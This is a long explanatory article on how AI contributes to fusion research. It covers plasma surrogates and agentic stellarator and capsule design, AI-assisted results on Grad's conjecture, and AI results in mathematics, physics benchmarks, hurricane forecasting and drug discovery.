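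Another approach is to keep the physics equations and use learned models only for some parts of the calculation. TORAX, an open-source simulator from Google DeepMind, calculates how heat, electric current and matter move through the core of a tokamak plasma, and it can incorporate learned models. It is also differentiable, meaning it can compute how a slight change to each input would affect the result. An optimizer can use this to decide which way to adjust the inputs instead of trying many variations.

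Commonwealth Fusion Systems uses the simulator TORAX to plan how it will run SPARC, its test tokamak. Devon Battaglia, who manages physics operations there, says TORAX has saved "countless hours" setting up and running simulations. Google DeepMind also plans to search very large numbers of simulated pulses for the settings that yield the most fusion power. A third project would train a controller to sweep SPARC's exhaust heat back and forth along the wall, so that no single spot takes all of it.

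Most of this was still a plan when the two companies announced their partnership in October 2025, and nobody can test it on SPARC until the machine runs. Google has invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, so it has a reason to present the work favorably. If the plans succeed, SPARC may reach its goals sooner, but the plans are for operating a machine that engineers have already designed.

### How much faster are learned models?

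Researchers often justify surrogates by their speed, and commonly report speedups of a thousand or a million times. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, Princeton plasma physicists McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked such claims for the equations that describe fluids and plasmas. They found 76 papers that reported that a machine-learning method beat a standard numerical one, but 60 of these (79%) used a weak standard method for the comparison.

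The papers made two kinds of mistake. Some used an inefficient standard method when much faster ones existed. Others compared a rough answer from a neural network with a very precise answer from a standard solver, which could also have run much faster at lower precision. One of the most cited papers reported a network up to 1,000 times faster than traditional solvers. When McGreivy and Hakim ran a standard method at similar accuracy, the network was only seven times faster, even though it ran on a graphics processor and the standard method ran on a laptop. They made this comparison for ten papers, and the standard method did better in seven.

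Failures also rarely get published. Of the 82 papers that met the review's criteria, only four reported that machine learning had done worse than the standard method. In a 2025 essay for the newsletter *Understanding AI*, McGreivy described taking up a popular neural-network method as a doctoral student because of its published successes, then struggling to make it work.

Speed comparisons usually leave out the cost of the training data too. McGreivy and Hakim recommend calculating how many times somebody has to use a surrogate before it repays that cost. If the surrogate is *s* times faster than the simulator, the break-even number *N* satisfies

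cost of data + cost of training + *N* × (simulator time ÷ *s*) = *N* × simulator time.

When *s* is very large, the third term almost disappears, and *N* is roughly the number of simulations in the training data, which is about 3,000 for the fuel capsule. A team that wants to assess a few hundred capsules would save computing time by simulating them directly, but the surrogate would be much better for assessing millions or exploring designs interactively.

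The criticism does not apply to everything in this field. McGreivy and Hakim excluded control problems, so their figures don't cover PACMAN, which was tested on a real tokamak. They also excluded surrogates that predict only overall quantities rather than solving the equations in full. Their search for papers ended in April 2023, so the 79% describes earlier research.

Some newer projects have made fair comparison easier. Padidar and colleagues published their 180,000 designs with standard tasks and evaluation rules, and included established stellarator design methods among the baselines. The 2024 review faulted a paper on fusion plasmas that reported a millionfold speedup, because the comparison was not at equal accuracy, but in 2026 Agnello and colleagues still cited a speedup of that size, for the same types of neural network and plasma equations, as already demonstrated.

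### Agents that search for designs

A surrogate speeds up each design iteration, but somebody still has to decide what to try. In three recent projects, an AI agent could make that decision. Two of them concern stellarators, which engineers usually design in two stages. They first find a good plasma shape and then find coils that can produce the necessary magnetic field.

In *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization*, Zhang, Meng and Xu (2026) used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6-sol to automate the first stage. Normally an expert runs an optimizer, checks what has improved and what has got worse, changes the settings and runs it again. Here the language model made the expert's decisions, while a physics code called DESC did all the calculations.

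Each round begins with a report on the current plasma shape. It lists how far the shape is from meeting each requirement, what the agent has already tried, how many rounds remain, and which moves have worked on other shapes. The language model then chooses a shape to continue from, either the latest one or an earlier one. It proposes four experiments, and for each it specifies three main things:

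- which features of the shape the optimizer may change, from broad outlines to fine detail;
- how much weight to give each goal;
- how long the optimizer may run.

Software rejects any plan that breaks the rules. DESC runs the four experiments and recalculates the properties of the resulting shapes. The language model compares the results, records the lessons in a short note, and picks a shape for the next round.

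The language model never draws the plasma's shape or decides whether a design succeeds. A design counts as valid only if it meets fixed limits on quasisymmetry, stability, the balance of forces, the twist of the field, the proportions of the doughnut-shaped plasma and the sharpness of its curves. DESC therefore checks each design, at least for the properties it calculates.

The researchers report on 23 starting shapes, which they took from a public database and adapted to hold a plasma under pressure. Five were valid at the start, and 19 were valid after eight rounds each. The median deviation from quasisymmetry fell by more than half, but the median starting shape was already well within the limit. The biggest defect was curvature, whose median fell from nearly twice the limit to just below it. To a large extent, the agent made otherwise good shapes acceptable by reducing overly sharp bends.

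In a longer run of 50 rounds, the agent acted more like an expert. In round 17 it accepted worse quasisymmetry in exchange for gentler curves, and it later built on that shape to reach better quasisymmetry than before. By round 44 it had cut the deviation from quasisymmetry to about a ninth of its original value. The last six rounds brought no further improvement, and the result was still about 40 times worse than the very ambitious target.

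The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't compare the language model with simpler methods. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that to find out how much the model's judgment contributes, they would need to test it against random choices, a fixed schedule and a rule that always takes the best immediate improvement, all with the same amount of computing. DESC's own optimizer might have rescued many of the shapes under any sensible schedule. The study also covers only one type of stellarator and leaves coils, turbulence and the confinement of fast particles for later work. Any of those three could rule out a shape that passed all of the study's tests.

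*A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization* (Kaptanoglu and Gil, 2026) describes software that sets up coils around a given plasma, optimizes them, tests the result with established physics codes and publishes a score on an online leaderboard. Either a language model or a genetic algorithm can choose what to run next. The language model has access to earlier results and excerpts from a few dozen papers. The genetic algorithm, a much older technique, makes random changes to the best solutions so far and keeps the ones that work.

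The genetic algorithm produced the best new design, which uses three coil shapes that symmetry repeats around the machine. Scaled up to a power plant, it would need about 60 kilometers less superconductor than an earlier three-coil design, and its sharpest bend is about half as tight. But the error in the magnetic field roughly doubled, to about 0.2%, and the largest force on the coils rose by nearly half. The language model's results were not ready, mainly because the researchers lacked steady funding for AI companies' fees. Language models' main contribution was writing most of the project's code.

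Kaptanoglu and Gil also included mechanical stress in the optimization, which they believe nobody had done before for stellarator coils. In a simple test, coils designed without regard to stress would have moved by up to 16 centimeters under magnetic forces. When the optimizer took stress into account, the movement fell to about 1 centimeter, but the field became somewhat less accurate. This is a small example of the trade-offs between physics and engineering that a whole plant would require. The supports in the model were simplified, and the researchers had not yet compared human designers with either program.

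The third project, by Shachar and colleagues, is the laser-fusion assistant that built the fuel-capsule surrogate. A planning agent takes instructions in plain English and passes tasks to other agents, which edit the simulation's input files, run jobs on a supercomputer and analyze the results. One agent then looks at graphs from the surrogate and suggests better layer thicknesses. It tested 20 capsules in each of nine rounds, and all 20 in the last round passed the theoretical threshold for ignition.

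Training the surrogate took 3,000 simulations, far more than the 180 capsules tested, so it would not have saved computation if it were used for this search alone. The agent's sampling was also flawed in at least one example. It proposed to spread its first 20 capsules evenly over all possible combinations by shuffling the five thicknesses independently. But in the first four capsules, all five thicknesses increase together from their minimums, so the set explores little more than a single line through the possible combinations. Later rounds can compensate for a poor start, but a person who read only the agent's explanation would not have noticed the problem.

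The ignition took place only in simulation. The researchers note that for real experiments they would need to calibrate the system with measurements and estimate its uncertainty. They also write that a more traditional optimizer would have succeeded at this task, and they see the agent's advantages as its flexibility and its ability to explain its choices. The agent's goals did not include designing a capsule that factories could produce cheaply in huge numbers, which a laser-fusion plant would need.

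All three projects show that software can keep a design loop going with little human help, but none shows that a language model searches better than a conventional algorithm. Experts' time is scarce, so an agent that only matched a competent specialist could be valuable if it ran day and night on hundreds of designs. Developers could also swap in better language models without changing much of the surrounding software. But the agent could still check only the properties of a design that the physics codes calculate.

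### AI in a fusion company

Proxima Fusion, a German company, is developing a stellarator power plant. In *How AI Changed the Way We Build at Proxima* (2026), its co-founder and chief engineer, Martin Kubie, writes that surrogate models let the company evaluate millions of candidate designs instead of hundreds, and show engineers how plasma performance trades off against cost and ease of manufacture.

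Kubie had not expected language models to change the work so quickly. More than 100 people at Proxima use GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, but only eight of them are professional software engineers. Mechanical engineers and magnet specialists who once struggled to program now build their own design tools with AI. The company has also worked with Google to develop an agent that works on design questions and analyzes data when someone mentions it in the office chat.

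These figures show that many people use the tools, but they don't measure how much time the tools save or whether the designs are better. The article is also partly a recruitment advertisement. In it, Kubie argues that AI transformed software first because software already had the right infrastructure. Programmers keep a record of every version of their code, run automatic tests after each change, and define exactly how the parts fit together. Hardware engineering has no equivalent yet, so Proxima is trying to build one.

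If an agent changes a line of code, a test can reveal within seconds that it has broken something elsewhere. But moving a cooling pipe in a stellarator might block a robot's path, weaken a support or reduce the amount of tritium the plant breeds. Checking all of this would involve several programs and specialists, and some of it would need a physical test. Kubie expects AI eventually to lead the design of hardware, but only once such a platform exists.

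### Which parts of a plant has AI reached?

AI has contributed most to work on the plasma, the coils that shape it and the fuel capsules used in laser fusion. It has also contributed to theory, including work on Grad's conjecture, a 59-year-old question about plasma equilibrium. The agents' designs cover only single components and reach only the first milestone, a design on paper. None of the three agent projects built a coil or fired a laser at a capsule. AI's successes on real machines have mainly been in prediction and control.

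Heat exhaust is an intermediate case. Researchers have used PACMAN to control the cool layer of gas that protects a tokamak's divertor, and Google DeepMind plans to sweep the heat along SPARC's wall for a similar purpose. Both would help operators protect a divertor, but neither provides a design for one that could survive for years in a power plant.

The work described here barely covers the blanket, tritium recovery, the choice of wall materials or remote maintenance. Agnello and colleagues cite a 2024 report that describes materials and tritium as particularly suitable for AI, but warn that data on neutron damage are scarce. Kaptanoglu and Gil mention that automated design might cover the blanket in future.

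So far, agents have worked where researchers already had a trusted physics code, such as DESC, that could check thousands of attempts. An agent writing a report on a whole plant, like Xcimer's on Athena, would also have to answer questions about tritium and maintenance, and it would have nothing as dependable to check its answers.

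## What did AI contribute to a 59-year-old question in fusion theory?

In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad conjectured that a doughnut-shaped plasma can be in perfect balance, with smoothly varying pressure, only if it has some symmetry. Stellarators generally lack the symmetries he had in mind, so he was in effect doubting that the ideal plasma their designers aim for exists even in theory. In September 2026 three mathematicians proved him wrong with help from language models. The same month, a physicist published simple formulas for such plasmas that he had found using AI. The authors disclosed how they had used the models, so their contributions can be distinguished from the models' in some detail.

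### Why Grad expected trouble

A confined plasma pushes outwards because its pressure is highest in the middle. In equilibrium, magnetic forces balance this push at every point. Physicists write the conditions as

(curl B) × B = grad p

div B = 0

Here B is the magnetic field and p is the pressure. In suitable units, curl B is the electric current in the plasma, and its cross product with B is the magnetic force. The gradient, grad p, points towards higher pressure, so the first equation requires an inward magnetic force exactly as strong as the outward push of the plasma's pressure. The second equation means that magnetic field lines never begin or end.

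The magnetic force is at right angles to the field, so the pressure cannot change along a field line. In a well-confined plasma, the lines lie on nested, doughnut-shaped flux surfaces around a central line called the magnetic axis. Particles travel quickly along field lines, so heat escapes easily if the lines wander from the core to the edge.

A field line on a flux surface travels the long way around the doughnut and usually winds the short way as well. The rotational transform is the number of turns the line makes the short way for each turn the long way. If this number is a fraction such as 2/3, the line eventually closes on itself, whereas if it is irrational, the line never closes and gradually covers the whole surface.

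The difficulty came from the closed field lines. A point moving along a closed line at a speed equal to the local field strength takes a certain time to complete the loop. Where the pressure varies smoothly, the equations require this time to be the same for all closed lines on one flux surface. An ideal tokamak meets this condition automatically, because rotating the plasma turns any closed line on a surface into any other. A stellarator lacks this symmetry. If its rotational transform varies from surface to surface, it has infinitely many surfaces with closed lines, packed arbitrarily close together. Satisfying the condition on all of them seemed to force the pressure to be flat, which would mean the field confined no plasma.

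Grad called a general class of smooth solutions "very unlikely". In 1985 he went further and said that, apart from certain symmetric exceptions, no family of solutions varies smoothly with a parameter. In the version mathematicians now use, the exceptions are plasmas with reflection symmetry in a plane, symmetry around an axis, or helical symmetry. Dietrich Lortz had found examples with reflection symmetry in 1970, but their rotational transform was zero, which makes them useless for confinement.

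Engineers have still built stellarators, such as Wendelstein 7-X in Germany. They design them with computer codes that find approximate equilibria. Some of the main codes, including VMEC and DESC, which checked the AI agent's plasma shapes in the previous section, assume nested flux surfaces. If Grad had been right, these codes would have been approximating equilibria that did not exist.

### The refutation

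*Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture* (Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) starts from a known equilibrium for an infinitely long, straight plasma whose elliptical cross-section tilts back and forth along its length. It shows that N repeating sections of this plasma can be bent into a closed ring and, after small corrections, still form a smooth equilibrium. Each section bends less when there are more of them, so the proof works for every sufficiently large N. The resulting plasma looks the same after a rotation by 1/N of a full turn, but has no other symmetry. Varying the tilt produces a smooth family of such equilibria, which Grad had conjectured could not exist.

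Bending the plasma upsets the balance of forces, and each correction leaves a smaller error that must also be corrected. The mathematicians had to prove that these corrections converge to an exact solution. This was the hard part, and it takes up most of their paper, which is more than 140 pages long.

The researchers began in July 2026 by setting up the problem and writing a detailed plan for the proof. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 to fill in technical details, help with calculations and comment on parts of the plan that were too vague. Under their continuous guidance, the same models wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Newer models helped finish the Lean verification and proofread the article, but the researchers say these models did not contribute to its mathematics.

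Lean is especially valuable for a proof this long, because a human referee could easily miss a mistake. The Lean check establishes that the theorem is true, but not that the plasma is useful. In these solutions, every field line runs only the short way around the torus, and the field vanishes on the magnetic axis. A stellarator's field runs mainly the long way around and must not vanish on the axis, so the plasma that disproved the conjecture hardly resembles a stellarator's.

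### A solution that fits on a page

Matt Landreman, a stellarator physicist at the University of Maryland, found solutions that look more like those for a stellarator. *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) gives two families of these solutions, written in ordinary functions such as square roots and sines. Landreman discovered them using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, which also drafted parts of the paper, and he confirmed all the equations by hand.

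The first family is simple enough to follow in full. It starts with an axisymmetric equilibrium B₀, a special case of one that the physicist L. S. Solov'ev published in 1968. This field has a convenient property:

(B₀ · grad)B₀ = −Dx, where D = diag(1, 1, 4)

The left-hand side is the magnetic tension, the pull that a curved field line exerts, much like a stretched string. On the right, x is the position (x, y, z), and D multiplies its coordinates by 1, 1 and 4. The tension is therefore (−x, −y, −4z), which pulls towards the center.

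To see why this helps, split the magnetic force into tension and magnetic pressure:

(curl B) × B = (B · grad)B − grad(|B|²/2)

A tension of −Dx is the negative gradient of Q = (x² + y² + 4z²)/2. Both terms on the right are then gradients, so a plasma pressure of p = constant − Q − |B|²/2 balances the force exactly.

The next step is to break the symmetry by stretching the field. Choose a number ε between 0 and 1, and let a = √(1 + ε), b = √(1 − ε) and A = diag(a, b, 1). The new field is

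B(x) = A B₀(A⁻¹x)

This stretches both the space and the field arrows by a factor of a in one horizontal direction, and shrinks them by a factor of b in the other. The divergence stays zero. The tension becomes −ADA⁻¹x. A and D are both diagonal, so the order in which they are multiplied makes no difference. A and A⁻¹ therefore cancel, and the tension is still −Dx. The stretched field is an exact equilibrium and is no longer axisymmetric. Most axisymmetric equilibria lack such a simple tension, and stretching them would generally ruin the balance.

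This also determines the field lines. If a point moves with velocity B, its acceleration is the tension, so

x″ = −x, y″ = −y, z″ = −4z

These equations describe three independent harmonic oscillators, like weights on springs. The x and y motions repeat after a time of 2π, and the z motion repeats twice in that time. Every field line therefore closes after one trip around the ring, winding twice around the magnetic axis on the way, which gives a rotational transform of 2. Every line takes the same time, 2π, to close, so the solution meets the equal-time condition that had worried Grad.

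Landreman's main example uses ε = 1/2, which stretches the field by about 1.22 in one direction and shrinks it to about 0.71 in the other. The magnetic axis keeps a constant distance of 0.87 from the vertical center line, but rises and falls by 0.25 twice per circuit. The number δ sets the size of the outermost flux surface and must be less than (1 − ε)²/4, here 1/16. Landreman chose δ = 1/64. If the pressure falls to zero at the edge, the ratio of average plasma pressure to average magnetic pressure, called beta, is

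β = 2δ / (1 − ε²/2 + δ) = (1/32) / (57/64) = 2/57, or about 3.5%

So the asymmetry is large and the plasma has a substantial pressure.

The second family has a more complicated formula but challenges Grad's reasoning more directly. Its rotational transform varies, in one example from about 2.2869 on the axis to 2.2878 at the edge. Even this tiny variation means that the plasma contains infinitely many surfaces with closed field lines and infinitely many without, the arrangement in which smooth pressure had seemed impossible.

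### Who did what?

In October, Landreman and three researchers connected with Google DeepMind extended both families in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (Issan, Citrin and colleagues, 2026). They removed a symmetry that many stellarators have, in which a half turn about a horizontal axis leaves the plasma's shape unchanged. In the first family, they added a term to Solov'ev's equilibrium before stretching it. In the second, they let a constant be complex, where Landreman had taken it to be real. They also confirmed that the equal-time condition holds on every surface with closed lines.

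The researchers gave a small team of Gemini 4 agents Landreman's paper and a list of the questions it left open. The agents produced promising candidates "within hours". The researchers then put the work through several rounds of adversarial review and rederived every result themselves.

Headlines that credited Gemini with disproving Grad's conjecture were wrong. Issan and colleagues themselves credit the earlier counterexamples to Gómez-Serrano's team and to Landreman, neither of whom reported using Gemini.

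| Paper | What people did | What the models did | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Serrano and colleagues | Set up the problem and planned the proof | Filled in details, helped with calculations, wrote the Lean code | Lean, plus the authors' own checking |
| Landreman | Confirmed the equations | Helped discover the solutions, drafted parts of the paper | Derivation by hand, comparison with numerical codes |
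| Issan and colleagues | Chose the problem, steered the agents, rewrote the paper | Proposed the extended solutions, wrote checking code, drafted parts of the paper | Independent derivation and symbolic algebra |

The models contributed more of the central idea in the second and third papers than in the first. The type of problem may explain this better than improvements in the models. Substituting a proposed formula into the equations shows whether it works, so a model can quickly try many ideas, including bad ones. A long existence proof can't be checked so easily, and the mathematicians supplied the strategy for that work.

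These accounts come from the authors and are incomplete. Landreman does not describe the prompts he used or how many attempts failed, so it is hard to judge how much the discovery depended on a specialist asking the right question. The third paper also had an unusually good starting point, since an expert had just published the method and a list of what to try next.

### What happened to Landreman's open questions

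Landreman ended with several questions for future research. By the end of November, other papers had answered most of them.

- **Can the field repeat a different number of times around the ring?** Landreman's fields repeat twice, while Wendelstein 7-X has five repeating sections. Issan, José and colleagues (2026), in *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods*, found formulas for any number, again with Gemini 4 agents.
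- **Can explicit solutions do without stellarator symmetry?** The October paper settled this, although its solutions still look the same after a half turn about the vertical axis. de Lacy and Sato (2026), in *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group*, then constructed an equilibrium with no symmetry at all, with help from GPT-6 Astra Ultra. Theirs is an infinite series rather than a short formula.
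- **Are there exact fields with no current in the plasma?** Sengupta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Nonsymmetric Vacuum Magnetic Fields with Nested Toroidal Surfaces*, found infinite families of them. López (2026), in *Exact nonsymmetric vacuum magnetic field with nested toroidal flux surfaces*, gave another example.
- **Are there exact force-free fields,** in which current flows only along the field and so exerts no force? Sengupta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Exact force-free three-dimensional toroidal equilibria and the sawtooth q(0) problem*, found these too.
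- **Can the rotational transform be the same irrational number everywhere?** Some of the current-free fields have this property, but they have no plasma pressure. Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture of Any Knot Type*, proved that solutions with pressure exist, even in plasmas tied in knots, but did not give a formula. An explicit solution with ordinary pressure still seems to be missing.
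- **Can an equilibrium without axial symmetry be exactly quasisymmetric?** This appears to be still open.

The last question matters most for a power plant. Flux surfaces confine field lines, but particles slowly drift off the lines. Quasisymmetry, a regularity in field strength, confines these particles about as well as a tokamak's symmetry does. Designers can already approximate it closely with numerical methods. An exact solution may be much harder to find, because when theorists expand the equations outwards from the magnetic axis, they get more conditions than unknowns. Bhattacharjee, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Exact analytic anisotropic three-dimensional equilibria with nested magnetic surfaces*, point out that such equations can still have solutions.

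### How much closer is a stellarator plant?

For an optimist, this is a strong result. Grad's question was central to stellarator theory and had been open for 59 years. Solov'ev's field had been in print for 58 of those years, and the stretching argument takes only a few lines, yet nobody had published it. A model helped a specialist find it, and other groups, most of them also using AI, answered several further questions in about two months. It is unclear how many people had looked for a simple formula, since experts had reason to think there wasn't one, but an optimist would say a model is useful because it can find what experts have stopped looking for.

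The solutions also let designers test a code on a problem whose exact answer they know. This matters because an undetected error in the code could mislead every design agent that relies on it. Sengupta and colleagues ran such tests with their current-free fields. Near the magnetic axis, VMEC's error in the rotational transform stayed between 0.001 and 0.003 however finely they divided the plasma, and one version of VMEC failed to converge for a second field. DESC's largest errors were around 0.0000002 or less, although it had the advantage of starting from the exact flux surfaces.

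A skeptic can reply that engineers were already designing stellarators without an answer to Grad's question. Landreman makes a modest claim, calling it "reassuring" to know that strongly asymmetric equilibria with perfect flux surfaces exist in principle. His paper does not design coils to produce the fields, analyze their stability or show that they confine particles well. It does not address wall materials, tritium or the rest of a plant, and was not meant to. It supplies some theory for one of the four milestones, a design on paper, but does not provide the design itself.

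Later papers have begun to examine the physics of these equilibria, with mixed results. Even an exact equilibrium can be useless if it is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip. In November, Issan and colleagues proved that all three of their new families are unstable, because neighboring bundles of field lines can swap places and release energy. The force-free fields do better on stability, since each has the lowest energy possible for its magnetic flux and twist inside a suitable fixed wall, but they have no pressure gradient. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a form of stability for plasmas whose pressure along the field differs from the pressure across it. However, they found no confined drift orbits in the part of their main example that they mapped, and had to use a different field to demonstrate them. Sengupta and colleagues leave the search for coil currents that would produce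 their fields to future work.

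## How much has AI achieved in the rest of science?

AI's results in other sciences range from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a lung drug that a few dozen patients have taken. These are hard to rank by importance but easy to order by how long it takes to check an answer. A computer can check a proof within a day, forecasters can compare a hurricane forecast with the actual storm within a week, and drug trials take years. This matters because AI often produces many wrong answers for each right one, so its usefulness depends on how easily people can discard the wrong ones.

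### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has achieved most in mathematics, which also has the cheapest and strictest checkers. In July 2026 it helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns maps that move every point (x, y, z) to a new point using only addition and multiplication. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squeezes volume near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never crushes space flat. According to the conjecture, another map of the same type could then always undo it. The counterexample fits on three lines:

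new x = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

new y = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

new z = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can check this by hand in a few minutes.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the map with Claude Fable 5 after his friend Akhil Mathew suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thought it much less important than a proof of the conjecture would have been, since it mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials". Mathew regretted that the answer came without a "why". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said in Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*,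 that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler.

That limit lasted about four months. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, which tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November Alpöge posted a proof that he had found with Claude. He released a four-page note and computer code, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organizations that support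 Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after he posted it.

Nobody could read 17 million lines. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one by computer too. At 50 lines a page, it would still fill about 1,500 pages, so Mathew's complaint applies to this version as well.

In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an "exotic" sphere, a space that can be stretched to match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but only if creases are allowed. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean accepted the proof for one such sphere, while OpenAI's six papers extend the result to infinitely many.

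The papers reach the result by two routes. The first uses monopoles, a tool that mathematicians borrowed from physics, and Lean has checked it. The second uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison and two colleagues had defined years earlier to tell four-dimensional spaces apart. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted to see the program succeed, and began a public project to put the second route into Lean too. People contributed something different to each of the three results. Mathew picked the Jacobian problem, Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof, and Morrison's group had built one of the tools for the exotic spheres before any model used it.

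OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a better idea of how often AI fails than famous successes do, because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released papers on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000, which is low enough for a model to produce many results even if it fails on nine problems out of ten.

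Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, so people still have to compare the two. This is often easy. One of the October papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages, but the formal statement of that result is nine lines long.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave of results. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen within six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Ranking by mentions prevents an AI company from choosing which successes count, but it measures how much people discuss a problem rather than how hard or useful it is. The count appeared on 2 December, two days before the exotic spheres.

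The count doesn't support a skeptic's suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples like the Jacobian one, which can depend more on searching than on insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that the share in OpenAI's release was also about a fifth (78 of 372).

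The results have had little practical effect so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct applications for any of the October papers, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he argues that people who harp on this misunderstand how mathematics eventually leads to new technology. He expects that the ideas in the papers would lead to practical uses if mathematicians took the time to understand them all. That is plausible, but this work would be slow and would delay any new technology.

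### Calculations with a known answer

Theoretical physicists also do calculations that others can check against a reference answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could offer whose answers were unpublished, easy to verify and hard to guess. They collected 50, on topics from black holes to biological physics. A leading expert in the right specialty would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and most other physicists would need much longer.

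In one problem, a fluid flows over a flat plate. Without hints, the agent has to set up a three-dimensional simulation, solve the equations of fluid flow, extract the velocities at a given height and work out the size of the dominant disturbances. The researchers required numerical answers so that software could grade the results.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of about $2.30. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five agents solved 21. Without web search, Astra solved 46 and wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but they went back to the experts and found that the errors were in the human solutions.

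Astra's one failure was an inverse problem, in which it had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either. This single failure is weak evidence about whether AI could find coils for a chosen stellarator plasma, which is also an inverse problem. The failed question depended partly on a play on words, and an engineer can test a proposed coil in a simulator.

The near-perfect score applies to one stage of research. The researchers describe their questions as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend an existing result. Before that stage, a physicist has to construct a theory, find a good question to ask of it and turn the question into something calculable. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is just as interesting. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at this, and when asked for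 new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. The researchers could not quantify these impressions. They also note that autonomous agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

Grading only the final number also has a weakness. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on reproducing and extending physics papers, stresses that a matching number does not make the argument behind it valid. This hardly matters for a textbook answer, but in a plant design, a number that is right for the wrong reason may become badly wrong when engineers change the coolant.

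### Forecasts that the weather checks

A hurricane forecast predicts where the storm's center will be at a given time, so anyone can later measure its error in kilometers. Forecasters issue new predictions every few hours during a storm. A single season therefore provides hundreds of tests, and no model can have memorized the answers.

Google DeepMind's AI model has forecast hurricanes very well. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day of warning can give a city time to evacuate. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that up to 6 September the model had predicted the paths of the 2026 season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

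The hurricane model is a specialized system trained on weather records, unlike the language models that prove theorems. When Google DeepMind introduced its cyclone forecasts in 2025, it said the model had been trained on nearly 5,000 storms from the previous 45 years. The model's success therefore shows what AI can do when thousands of examples already exist and more will soon follow. It is also a success in prediction rather than design.

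### Experiments in laboratories and patients

Laboratory scientists have to make what AI proposes before they can test it. Their best results are real but far fewer, and most come from specialized models.

In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The models had learned from DNA sequences instead of text, and the team used a well-studied virus with only 11 genes as a template. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. The success rate of about 5% was enough because the laboratory could test hundreds of small genomes side by side.

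Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) did something similar for antibiotics in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*. Their software generated more than 36 million possible compounds and filtered them for predicted activity, toxicity and novelty. Chemists made 24 of them, and seven killed bacteria selectively. Two of those seven reduced infections in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhea and the other against the hospital superbug MRSA. Making the molecules was the hard part, so the researchers had to trust the software to narrow millions of candidates to a couple of dozen.

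The strongest result in patients is probably for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Software from Insilico Medicine identified the protein to target and helped design the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report a 12-week trial with 71 patients. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less.

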